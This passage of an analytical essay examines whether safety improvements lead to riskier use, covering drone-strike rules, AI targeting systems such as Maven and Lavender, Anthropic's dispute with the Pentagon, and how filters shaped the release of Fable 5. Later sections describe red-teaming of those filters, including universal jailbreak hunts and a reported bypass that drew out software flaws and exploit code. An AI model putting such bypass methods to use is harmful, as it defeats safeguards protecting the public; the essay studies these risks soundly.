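The Columbia Law School Human Rights Institute explained that the groups that track strikes get their death figures mainly from news reports because the government publishes so little, and that reporters often couldn't reach the tribal areas. The totals vary a lot. Zenko (2014) averaged the estimates of three such groups and got 376 civilian deaths in Pakistan by June 2014, which is below even the Bureau's minimum of 416. Reporting errors could produce a sudden fall in recorded civilian deaths only if they changed over time, for example if reporters became more willing to accept that the dead were militants.

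Civilian deaths per strike had already started to fall before July 2011. The Bureau's minimum count works out to about 1.5 civilian deaths per strike for the whole period before the cutoff, 0.7 for 2010 alone (89 deaths in 128 strikes), and 0.2 after the cutoff. The New York Review of Books reported that the minimum civilian share of deaths also fell, from 14% in 2011 to 2.5% in 2012. The decline looks more like a long improvement that the rule accelerated than a single break. If so, the figure of 320 is probably too high, because it assumes that without the rule the later strikes would have been as deadly as Obama's earlier ones.

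Bennett-Jones (2015), a journalist who worked with the Bureau, listed several improvements that were happening at the same time: drones could stay in the air longer, their missiles had smaller warheads, and the United States had spent huge sums on intelligence about the region. Raman and colleagues reply that better technology had not stopped strikes from killing civilians while the looser standard applied. They also acknowledge that the United States had killed the most threatening leaders by 2011, so the remaining targets may have been less important. Forgoing a strike to spare a target's family is easier when the target is less important.

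Yemen gives a rough comparison. Before the 2013 speech, at least 54 strikes there had killed between 49 and 56 civilians. In the 20 months after it, 23 strikes killed between seven and 24. Civilian deaths per strike therefore fell by somewhere between nothing and about two-thirds. In Pakistan, 42 strikes over the same 20 months killed at most six civilians. Bennett-Jones suggested that American intelligence was worse in Yemen, or that the military, which had more control there, applied the rule less strictly than the CIA did in Pakistan. If the second explanation is right, the contrast is evidence that the rule reduced civilian deaths, since they fell most where officials followed it most closely.

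The number of strikes also fell, which explains some of the drop in total deaths. If strikes had become rarer but no safer, monthly deaths would have fallen from about 12 to about seven. They fell below two, so the drop in deaths per strike had the larger effect. The researchers found no sudden drop in the number of strikes or in combatant deaths at the cutoff, which makes it less likely that they mistook a shortage of targets for the effect of the rule. But strikes did become less frequent over the following years, partly for reasons other than the rule, such as a pause of about six months while Pakistan's government tried to negotiate with the Taliban.

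The rule may also have worked without making any particular strike safer, because refusing the riskiest strikes lowers the average number of deaths per strike. The invented air force did the opposite when it began bombing the city, which raised its average. A crew that waits for a target to drive away from his house likewise replaces a strike in a dangerous setting with one in a less dangerous setting.

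The rule probably saved many lives, though the figure of 320 depends on a doubtful assumption. As strikes became safer for civilians, the United States carried out fewer of them and chose less dangerous settings, which is the opposite of what a simple version of risk compensation theory would predict.

### Two rule changes in Afghanistan

In the declared war in Afghanistan, commanders tightened the rules on air strikes in 2009, and the Trump administration loosened them in 2017. Aircraft used much the same bombs and missiles throughout.

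In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander, told his forces to limit air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be, with exceptions for troops in danger. By UN counts, air strikes killed 552 civilians in 2008, 359 in 2009 and 171 in 2010. American and allied aircraft released more weapons after the change, about 5,100 in 2010 compared with just over 4,100 in 2009. Deaths per thousand weapons therefore fell by about 60%, which far outweighed the rise in use of roughly a quarter.

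The order was meant to reduce deaths, and they halved within a year, so it probably contributed. Other changes in 2010 may also have helped, above all the arrival of tens of thousands of extra American troops, who could see more of what was happening on the ground.

Raman and colleagues describe McChrystal's proposal for a medal for "courageous restraint", which soon failed. Under his approach, more civilians survived but more American soldiers died. He had tried to move some of the risk from civilians to soldiers, the opposite of what the United States did in Raqqa. That made the rule unpopular with the soldiers who had to follow it, and so harder to keep.

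The US loosened the restrictions in steps. In June 2016 Obama gave commanders more freedom to attack the Taliban, who were threatening several cities. In 2017 the Trump administration went further, in part by dropping the requirement that enemy fighters be close to friendly troops before aircraft could strike them. The next table combines UN counts of civilians killed by international air strikes with US Air Force counts of weapons released.

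| | Civilian deaths | Weapons released | Deaths per 1,000 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 127 | 1,337 | 95 |
| 2017 | 154 | 4,361 | 35 |
| 2018 | 393 | 7,362 | 53 |
| 2019 | 546 | 7,423 | 74 |

Civilian deaths from air strikes by international forces in Afghanistan rose by 330% between 2016 and 2019, to 546. Neta Crawford of the Costs of War project at Brown University published the percentage in 2020 and attributed the rise to the looser rules. The UN counted 700 civilian deaths from air strikes by all sides in 2019, and the Afghan Air Force caused most of the deaths that international forces did not. News reports also gave the total of 700, but BBC's *Civilians killed in air strikes in Afghanistan soars by more than 300%* wrongly attributed all of them to the United States and its allies.

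The table complicates Crawford's explanation. From 2016 to 2019, the number of weapons grew more than fivefold, faster than the number of deaths, so the average weapon was slightly less deadly in 2019. On that comparison, the whole increase in deaths came from heavier bombing. From 2017 to 2019, the number of weapons grew by 70% and deaths per weapon doubled, which suggests that aircraft were also attacking more dangerous places. Neither baseline is ideal, because the 2016 rate rests on a small number of bombs and a few very deadly strikes, and the rules changed partway through 2017.

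The bombing had other motives too. Researchers quoted by the BBC thought that the United States was relying more on aircraft because it had fewer troops on the ground, and that it wanted to push the Taliban to negotiate. Looser rules allowed a heavier campaign that the administration wanted anyway. The case shows most clearly that deaths from the same weapons can rise several-fold within three years once political leaders want to use them more.

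The US military rejected Crawford's conclusions. Its spokesman, Colonel Sonny Leggett, called the analysis one-sided, saying it relied on disputed data and ignored civilians killed by the Taliban and the Islamic State (Gul, 2020, *US Slams New Study on Afghan Civilian Casualties*). He also pointed to a UN report that civilian casualties from American air strikes had "all but ceased" since 29 February 2020, the date of the US withdrawal agreement with the Taliban.

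The Taliban killed far more civilians, but that doesn't explain why deaths from air strikes rose. The objection about data is more serious, because the military and the UN often disagreed about who had died in a strike. Even so, to produce an increase this large, the UN's counts would have had to become much less accurate, and only after 2017. Leggett's last point supports the view that policy drives the total, because casualties fell sharply when Washington decided to stop most of its bombing, even though the accuracy of its bombs hadn't changed.

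As the United States cut back its airstrikes, the Afghan air force flew more missions against the Taliban. It killed 86 civilians in the first six months of 2020 and 70 in the next three. Those figures are much smaller than the American ones for 2019, so total civilian deaths from airstrikes still fell, but counting only American strikes would overstate the improvement.

### Outside scrutiny in Yemen

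Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates carried out more than 25,000 air raids on Yemen between 2015 and 2022, in a war against the Houthi movement that was separate from the American drone campaign. Bales and Mutschler, in *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, report that more than a third of the raids hit civilian sites, including farms, markets, hospitals and water plants. They argue that most of these raids were deliberate and meant to make life unbearable in areas the Houthis held. Carpet-bombing a well or a fishing boat with unguided bombs would have been wasteful, but guided weapons made it practical to attack such targets.

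If Bales and Mutschler are right, this is different from risk compensation. A commander who wants to spare civilians may use better accuracy to attack closer to them, but he still sees their deaths as a reason not to attack. If a commander is aiming at a water plant, a more accurate bomb does more harm per use, and no collateral damage estimate would make him hold back.

Outside pressure seemed to reduce attacks on civilian targets. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, foreign governments and media began to look harder at Saudi Arabia's actions in Yemen, and the attacks declined for a time. They rose again when UN monitoring weakened. Bales and Mutschler conclude that international pressure was the main restraint, since neither government had to fear voters or independent courts at home.

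The timing fits, but the war also changed at those moments. A ceasefire around the port of Hodeidah began in December 2018, two months after the murder, and fighting intensified around the city of Marib in 2021, the year the UN's Human Rights Council ended its investigation. Both would have affected the number of raids regardless of outside scrutiny. The American-led campaign against the Islamic State in Syria provides more persuasive evidence. When Saudi and Emirati aircraft joined it, they flew under American targeting rules and with American intelligence, and their strikes concentrated more narrowly on military targets. The same air forces thus behaved differently under American supervision, although they were also fighting a different enemy for different reasons.

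### Rules that each president can change

In Trammell's model, a developer who is free to choose responds to a safety improvement by taking more risk. Rules limit that freedom, and in Pakistan after 2011 and Afghanistan after 2009 they seem to have preserved most of the safety gain. Greater risk-taking therefore does not inevitably offset a safety gain, even with a weapon that is very easy to use. But the evidence comes from periods when officials wanted to reduce civilian deaths and were under pressure to do so. The same government later relaxed its restraint without any new weapon to justify the change.

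Officials can also weaken a rule without changing its wording, by deciding that it doesn't apply to a particular place or person. Obama's near-certainty standard covered only strikes outside "areas of active hostilities". When he began bombing the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria in 2014, the White House said that the standard did not apply there. Thousands of strikes soon followed in those two countries, far more than there had ever been in Pakistan and Yemen. Until November 2016, American forces attacked individual members of the Somali group al-Shabaab whom they linked to al-Qaeda, or acted in defence of their partners. That month, his administration declared the whole group an "associated force" of al-Qaeda, which made every member a lawful target.

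The standard has changed with nearly every administration. Trump went back to reasonable certainty in 2017. In 2021, Joe Biden brought in temporary limits that resembled Obama's and moved decisions on strikes back to the White House. The Kabul strike that August appears to have been an exception. In January 2022, his defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered the military to draw up a plan to reduce civilian harm. The Pentagon published it in August and then set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to advise and train commanders. In October, Biden formally restored near certainty for strikes outside war zones.

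The second Trump administration reversed much of this in early 2025. The new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave commanders more authority to approve strikes outside war zones, and the Pentagon moved to close the new centre and the office that handled civilian harm policy. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative, the United States had acknowledged 46 drone or air strikes in Somalia partway through 2026, which put it on course for a record that year. Obama had ordered at most 39 there in eight years. The looser rules probably made some of the 2026 strikes easier to approve, but the total doesn't show how many strikes they affected or how many civilians were nearby.

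## AI in target selection and autonomous weapons

Rules and analysts' time both limited how many people the United States attacked in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Before a planned strike, someone has to watch hours of drone video, compare it with phone records and informants' reports, decide who or what to attack, and check who else is nearby. Software now does part of each of these jobs. It may lower the chance of hitting the wrong person, because it can search far more data than an analyst can. It also lets an air force produce many more targets in a day.

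### What the software adds

The best-known American system is Project Maven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes its two main parts. Computer vision models search drone and satellite video for people, vehicles and other objects. The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, shows their results on one screen with radar, text reports and other data, so that staff can pick targets and pass them on quickly.

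Palantir also sells tools for estimating who might be near a target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes one that searches a circle around the proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. The official list of protected sites can be out of date, so optional AI tools also look for signs of civilians in recent photos, social media posts and aid workers' reports. An officer accepts or rejects each finding. But the customer decides how wide the circle is, which databases to search and how often to run the check.

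Early versions of Maven were less accurate than people. According to 2024 Pentagon data reported in Air Force Times, human analysts identified 84% of objects correctly, while Maven identified about 60%, and fewer than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer models may do better. A system that is less accurate than an analyst can still help if it points to footage that nobody would have had time to watch.

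The gain in speed can easily outweigh a gain in accuracy. Suppose analysts produce 10 targets a day, 20% of them wrong, and an air force strikes them all. It hits two wrong targets a day. If software then halves the error rate but raises production to 100 targets a day, the air force hits 10 wrong targets a day. The error rate would have to fall to 2% to get back to two.

The software produces extra targets because analysis takes less work, which is not necessarily risk compensation. The extra targets would appear even if the software were no more accurate than the analysts, much as a lower price brought Fable 5 some of its extra users. Risk compensation occurs when commanders give the software a larger role, or accept more dangerous strikes, because they trust its results.

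### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel used several such systems in the war in Gaza that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, and The Conversation describes three. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, picks out buildings and facilities that militants may be using. Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Where's Daddy? tracks the people Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they go home, often to their families.

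The Gospel could reportedly produce 100 targets a day. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that its officers had once produced about 50 a year in Gaza. If the system produced 100 targets every day and the air force attacked the same share of them as before, the error rate would have to fall by more than 99.8% to keep the air force from attacking more wrong targets.

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on anonymous interviews with Israeli intelligence officers who had used the AI system of that name. They said the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war. The system marked as many as 37,000 people, and officers did not have to check why it had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer said that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to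 make sure it was a man, and that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" (Longreads, 2024).

According to Abraham, the army gave this sweeping permission about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and judged about 90% of them correct. At that rate, some 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have had no real link to a militant group, although the army did not attack everyone the system marked.

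A test of the system's accuracy thus gave the army a reason to drop the individual checks that might have caught errors. But the army also wanted speed. Three years before Abraham's report, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic intelligence unit, had published a pseudonymous book proposing a machine that would generate thousands of targets. The Washington Post found that the army used AI to keep up the pace of strikes after it ran out of the Hamas targets it had compiled before the war. The army might therefore have dropped the checks even if the system had scored below 90%, in which case the test was more a justification for the decision than its cause.

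The Israeli military says that human analysts make the final decision on targets and that their decisions comply with the law of armed conflict. It has described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. The officers agree that a person approved each target, but they disagree with the military about how much review that approval involved. No one outside the military has had access to the records that could settle the disagreement.

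### Software, rules and bombs

Lavender's errors explain only a small part of the harm that the army's rules allowed. Nordot reports that officers could kill 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a low-level Hamas member and as many as 100 in an attack on a commander. The Washington Post also found that the limit had risen from one civilian before the war to 15, though it linked that figure to high-level operatives.

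Suppose the army attacks 100 people marked by Lavender, and 10 of them are civilians. With a limit of 15 bystanders per strike, the attacks could kill up to 1,510 civilians. If the software made no mistakes and the army cancelled the 10 wrong strikes, the maximum would fall by 160, or about 11%. If the army used those 10 strikes on real Hamas members instead, it would fall by only 10. Lowering the limit to one bystander without improving the software would cut the maximum to 110. These figures are upper limits, and the average strike presumably killed fewer people than the rules allowed. But they show that, with a limit this high, better identification can do little to protect bystanders.

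Abraham's sources said the army preferred unguided bombs for low-ranking targets because it did not want to spend expensive guided ones on them. This choice increased the harm, because a bomb that brings down a whole building kills the neighbours even if the software has identified the right man.

Still, the software added to the danger created by the permissive rules. An alert that a man has gone home makes his house the easiest place to attack him, and an attack on a family home endangers bystanders far more than an attack on a military post. Without software to name tens of thousands of junior members, the army probably could not have attacked so many of them, whatever its rules allowed.

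### Maven in Somalia

The US military introduced Maven's computer vision in Somalia in December 2017, which allows a rough comparison of the years before and after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures that Shabibi took from Airwars' records of alleged American strikes.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
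| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

If strikes had stayed as deadly as before, 153 of them would have killed about 60 civilians. So about two-thirds of the increase came from more strikes and a third from deadlier ones. The change in deadliness is uncertain. With so few strikes, a gap as large as the one between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

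Maven's contribution to the rise in strikes is unknown. Shortly before it arrived, the Trump administration had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which lifted the near-certainty standard there. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures don't support the claim that Maven protected civilians, but they don't rule it out, because the looser rules could have hidden an improvement.

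### Iran and the school in Minab

Maven had become central to American targeting by the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

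That pace is high, but the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which was planned over many months, involved more strikes without any of this software. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises an account by Bloomberg, whose sources said Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. So the main change may be how quickly a military can find new targets once it has used up its prepared ones.

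Even then, targets can run out. In July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. In Trammell's terms, the campaign had reached a ceiling unrelated to safety. The Israeli army in Gaza had avoided such a ceiling by treating low-ranking members as targets, and the number of possible targets depends heavily on such decisions.

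The worst known mistake of the Iran war came on its first day, when American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon has not published its own inquiry, so the account of what went wrong comes from officials who spoke to reporters.

The error long predated the software. The school had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base, but a wall had separated the two since about 2016. Satellite images that The New York Times reviewed showed new public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, still coded the building as a military target. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to the main database.

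Maven then included the site among its recommended targets. Some staff at Central Command had expected the system to flag old or inconsistent information, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relayed an American report. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence. But The New Arab reports that, according to CNN's sources, officials ignored warnings, including alerts in the target-development platform itself, for reasons of "expediency".

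In the first account, staff trusted the software to make a check it did not make. In CNN's account, they had the warning but were too rushed to act on it. Each account may be true of different people. Only misplaced trust would be risk compensation, since people in a hurry can make the same mistake with paper maps.

Rules and staffing had also changed. The Pentagon had hired about 166 people under the 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, but the Trump administration later cut most of that work. Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the school before the strike. Soon after the war began, Hegseth criticised "stupid rules of engagement" (Michigan Public, 2026). He had cut the safeguards because he thought they got in the way of winning, and there is no sign he did so because AI had made them unnecessary.

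### Could AI protect civilians?

Minab is also an argument for military AI. Anyone who compared the target list with commercial satellite images could have seen a football pitch, and a program could make that comparison for every target. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Software that caught even some of those errors could save many lives. It would also help the military, since the same researchers found that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians.

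Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, doubts that this will happen by itself. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing work can make the same errors faster. He told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". That suggests the problem is more what militaries order than what is technically possible.

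Where such tools work, commanders may use the added safety to attack more. David Deptula, a retired general who ran air operations early in the Afghan war, said restrictions had held planners back more than a lack of intelligence or technology. In 2015, planners told him that approval for a target in Syria could take over 45 days, because for some targets the rules required certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Air & Space Forces Magazine suggests AI could overcome such delays by giving commanders more assurance. Some strikes that would otherwise be delayed or never happen would then go ahead.

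Critics also doubt that the systems are safe enough to justify that confidence. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, argues there is no evidence that military AI meets basic safety-engineering standards, and that only the makers and users know how systems such as Lavender perform. It wants a moratorium until rigorous tests provide that evidence.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) write in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that in older fields such as nuclear power, elected representatives, regulators and experts helped decide how much risk was acceptable, and engineers then had to show that a system stayed within that limit. They accuse AI companies and safety groups of keeping engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" while weakening their meaning, which speeds up military adoption at a lower standard. If they are right,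 much of the danger comes from false safety claims.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Two days before the war with Iran began, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused a demand from the US defence department (which now calls itself the Department of War) that AI companies permit "any lawful use" of their models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic said that new contract language from the department made almost no progress on either exception (Fortune, 2026).

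Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to improve its reliability, but the department had not accepted. Separately, he wrote that without proper oversight such weapons can't be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist yet.

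On 4 March, the Department of War confirmed that it had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Amodei announced in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the company would challenge the designation in court. Crootof finds the warning about reliability credible because military contractors normally have a strong incentive to exaggerate what their products can do.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government argued that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence. It recommended a research programme on interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs), control and robustness, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Many AI safety researchers study the same problems for other reasons, such as preventing models from deceiving their users.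 If they succeed, they will also remove one of the obstacles to autonomous weapons.

How much that matters depends on who is holding back. In this dispute, Anthropic was worried about reliability, while the Pentagon demanded freedom to use the model as it was. The Pentagon was free to buy from another company, and Amodei offered to help it switch. If the Pentagon is willing to deploy unreliable weapons, reliability research mostly makes those weapons less likely to kill the wrong people. If it is unwilling, or if every capable supplier refused as Anthropic did, the same research could lead to weapons that would otherwise not exist.

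Military use of AI in target selection suggests that poor reliability does little to prevent deployment. The US military used Maven when it was worse than human analysts at recognising objects, and Israel accepted an error rate of about one in ten in decisions about whom to kill. In both cases a person approved the strike, which may have made the errors seem more acceptable. Anthropic also based its limit on human approval. The uses it excluded did not include a model that suggests targets for people to approve, and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

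### Which objections depend on reliability?

Some objections would lapse if the systems worked well enough. The moratorium AI Now calls for would last only until someone can show that the systems are safe. Amodei's main objection to autonomous weapons is conditional in the same way.

An enemy will try to fool the machine, so reliability in tests would not be enough. In a DARPA test that Crootof describes, eight Marines got past a system trained to recognise Marines, some by turning somersaults, some by hiding under a cardboard box and one by pretending to be a fir tree. One Ukrainian told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. Opponents will look for new tricks as better models overcome some of the existing ones.

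Other objections concern decisions that have no correct answer. In 2010, Houston Cantwell was flying an F-16 over an American convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from buildings in a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings. He and his wingman decided not to, because the bombs would also have destroyed nearby buildings and the gunfire wasn't killing anyone. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later. The programmers of an autonomous aircraft would have had to choose how much risk to the convoy it should accept, and perfect sensors wouldn't have helped them choose. Depending on their choice, the aircraft could have identified every gunman correctly and still dropped the bombs.

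A government also can't tell from the accuracy of its strikes whether they serve any purpose. Steven Feldstein, a former US official who studies military technology, told O'Connor that leaders in the Iran war had confused the speed and number of strikes with victory. Better accuracy would make accidents rarer, but it wouldn't create a legal remedy for the people they still killed. Crootof points out that the law provides none if nobody acted wilfully.

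Better technology would strengthen Amodei's objection to mass surveillance. He objected that AI can assemble scattered data about people's movements, web browsing and associations into a complete picture of their lives, and a more reliable system would do this better. A more reliable weapon would likewise be more dangerous in the hands of a government that wants to kill civilians or political opponents.

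A machine that made fewer mistakes would weaken the case for human control if people want that control only to catch mistakes, but not if they want a person to be responsible for each killing. In November 2026, governments at a UN conference were deciding whether to begin negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons. The UN's definition covers only systems that both select and attack a target, so it would exclude Maven, and also Lavender as long as an officer spends 20 seconds on each name.

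## Safeguards and the release of more capable AI models

AI companies openly link safeguards to release, whereas with weapons, analysts have to infer whether a safety improvement led to wider use. Under the companies' safety frameworks, a company that finds a new model dangerous may release it once its safeguards are good enough, so better safeguards lead to wider release by design. Whether this increases total harm depends mostly on what the company would have done without the safeguards.

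### How a release decision works

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Staff first test what a new model can do, for example whether it would give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. They compare the result with a threshold the company set in advance. If the model is well below the threshold, the company can release it with ordinary safeguards. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company must first add stronger safeguards, such as filters on requests, limits on who gets access and better protection against theft of the model.

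An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had crossed a threshold once the company had added the required safeguards and a further test had confirmed that the model didn't need stronger ones. This rule resembles the invented air force's limit of one expected death per strike, because it sets a standard for each model but doesn't limit how many people use the model or how often.

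The steps also leave a lot to the company's judgement. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, although it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low (Anthropic, 2026). On 10 February 2026, it said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It also said the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced that threshold with a higher one in version 3.0 of the policy.

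Version 3.0 also dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause if it couldn't add adequate safeguards in time. Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals. It now promises some safeguards whatever its competitors do, but will adopt stronger ones only if other companies do too or if it has a clear lead. It later added that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should. Williams and Freund think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks, though they had doubted it would ever pause, and the old policy already had an escape clause.

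The change makes risk compensation less likely, but for a bad reason. Better safeguards bring a release forward when a company is waiting for them, but a company that won't wait would release the model anyway, so better safeguards can only make that release safer.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 did not come from this policy. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. But version 3.0 has no threshold for hacking. Under the policy, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It believed, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

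Anthropic's framework would apparently have allowed a general release, but the company held the model back by a separate decision. This is some evidence that at least one company shows more restraint than its written rules require. The restraint was voluntary, though, so the company could end it whenever it judged its safeguards good enough.

Anthropic said in April, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that its eventual goal was to let its users deploy models of this class "at scale". It said it first needed safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, which it planned to test on a less dangerous model.

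Access then widened quickly. About 50 organisations took part at first, and in early June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. On 9 June, nine weeks after the original announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public because its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". The vetted organisations got Mythos 5, the same model without the filters on hacking requests.

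The prospect of a release also led to more safety work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before the launch. A company that could release the model without safeguards would have had less reason to do this.

The safeguards did well in tests. Outside researchers competing for rewards spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviour, and did not find one. One testing partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, some of them using 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and the model complied with none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short period of testing, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks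 completely.

These tests measure how well the filters resist known kinds of attack, not how much harm they prevent. In the worked example by Anterola and colleagues, safeguards had to remove about 98.5% of the harm per use to make up for opening a model to the public. Anthropic hasn't published a comparable figure for Fable 5. Even a filter that stops 99% of harmful requests may remove much less than 99% of the harm, because attackers can try again. With 100 independent attempts, an attacker would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Anthropic keeps data from all use of these models for 30 days, which matters because it helps the company spot attacks spread over many requests.

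Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that tests of a model and its filters are necessary but can't establish that the model is safe in use, because accidents also depend on the people and organisations around it. Their example is a subsystem that Boeing added to its 737 MAX 8 airliner. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem had worked well in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways, Boeing did not tell the pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Fable 5's filters likewise moved from testing to a very large and varied public, although Anthropic can change a filter much faster than Boeing could change a plane.

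### What Anthropic did with better filters

Three days after the launch, on 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

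The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's filters and made it identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code, so the bypass had exposed no capability unique to Fable 5. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

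The new filter also blocked more harmless requests. Making any filter stricter lets fewer dangerous requests through but blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and accepted the annoyance to users so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

A more accurate filter can improve either side of this trade-off. The company can catch more dangerous requests while blocking the same number of harmless ones, or it can let more harmless requests through while catching the same number of dangerous ones. With the second choice, the improvement allows more use, just as better guidance can allow an air force to attack closer to houses.

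Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it thought the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. Waiting for better filters would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August, after retraining the filter, Anthropic reported that about 85% fewer biology requests were going to a weaker model. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes this as loosening the guardrails.

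That description is only partly fair. Most of the newly allowed requests are about topics like lab results, symptoms and school biology, where the harm per use is close to zero, so even a large increase would add very little to total harm. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked. The danger would come from any harmful requests that the narrower filter misses. Anthropic checked that the filter would still "generally" catch harmful content, but its announcement doesn't give the share of harmful requests missed before and after the change.

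The next version allowed a more dangerous kind of task. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users may now ask the model to find software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. In June, a trick that made Fable 5 find flaws was followed by a suspension of nearly three weeks. There is a good argument for allowing the task, since defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them and weaker models could already find some of them, but attackers need to find flaws too. With this change and more accurate filters, users of Anthropic's coding tool see about 60% fewer interventions per session.

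The models were also becoming more capable. Mythos 5.1 is better at biology than Mythos 5, but Anthropic judged that it fell short of the next capability threshold and gave it the same safeguards. Between two thresholds, a developer can make a model more capable without having to add safeguards, even though a failure of the existing ones could then cause more damage.

By November, Anthropic was treating the link between safeguards and access as routine. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that having strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology "allows us to make it available to all users".

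### Training from human feedback

An older safety technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, may have had a much larger effect on the use of AI. In this method, people compare a model's answers and pick the better ones. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano and other researchers developed the method partly as a step towards AI systems that do what people want. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

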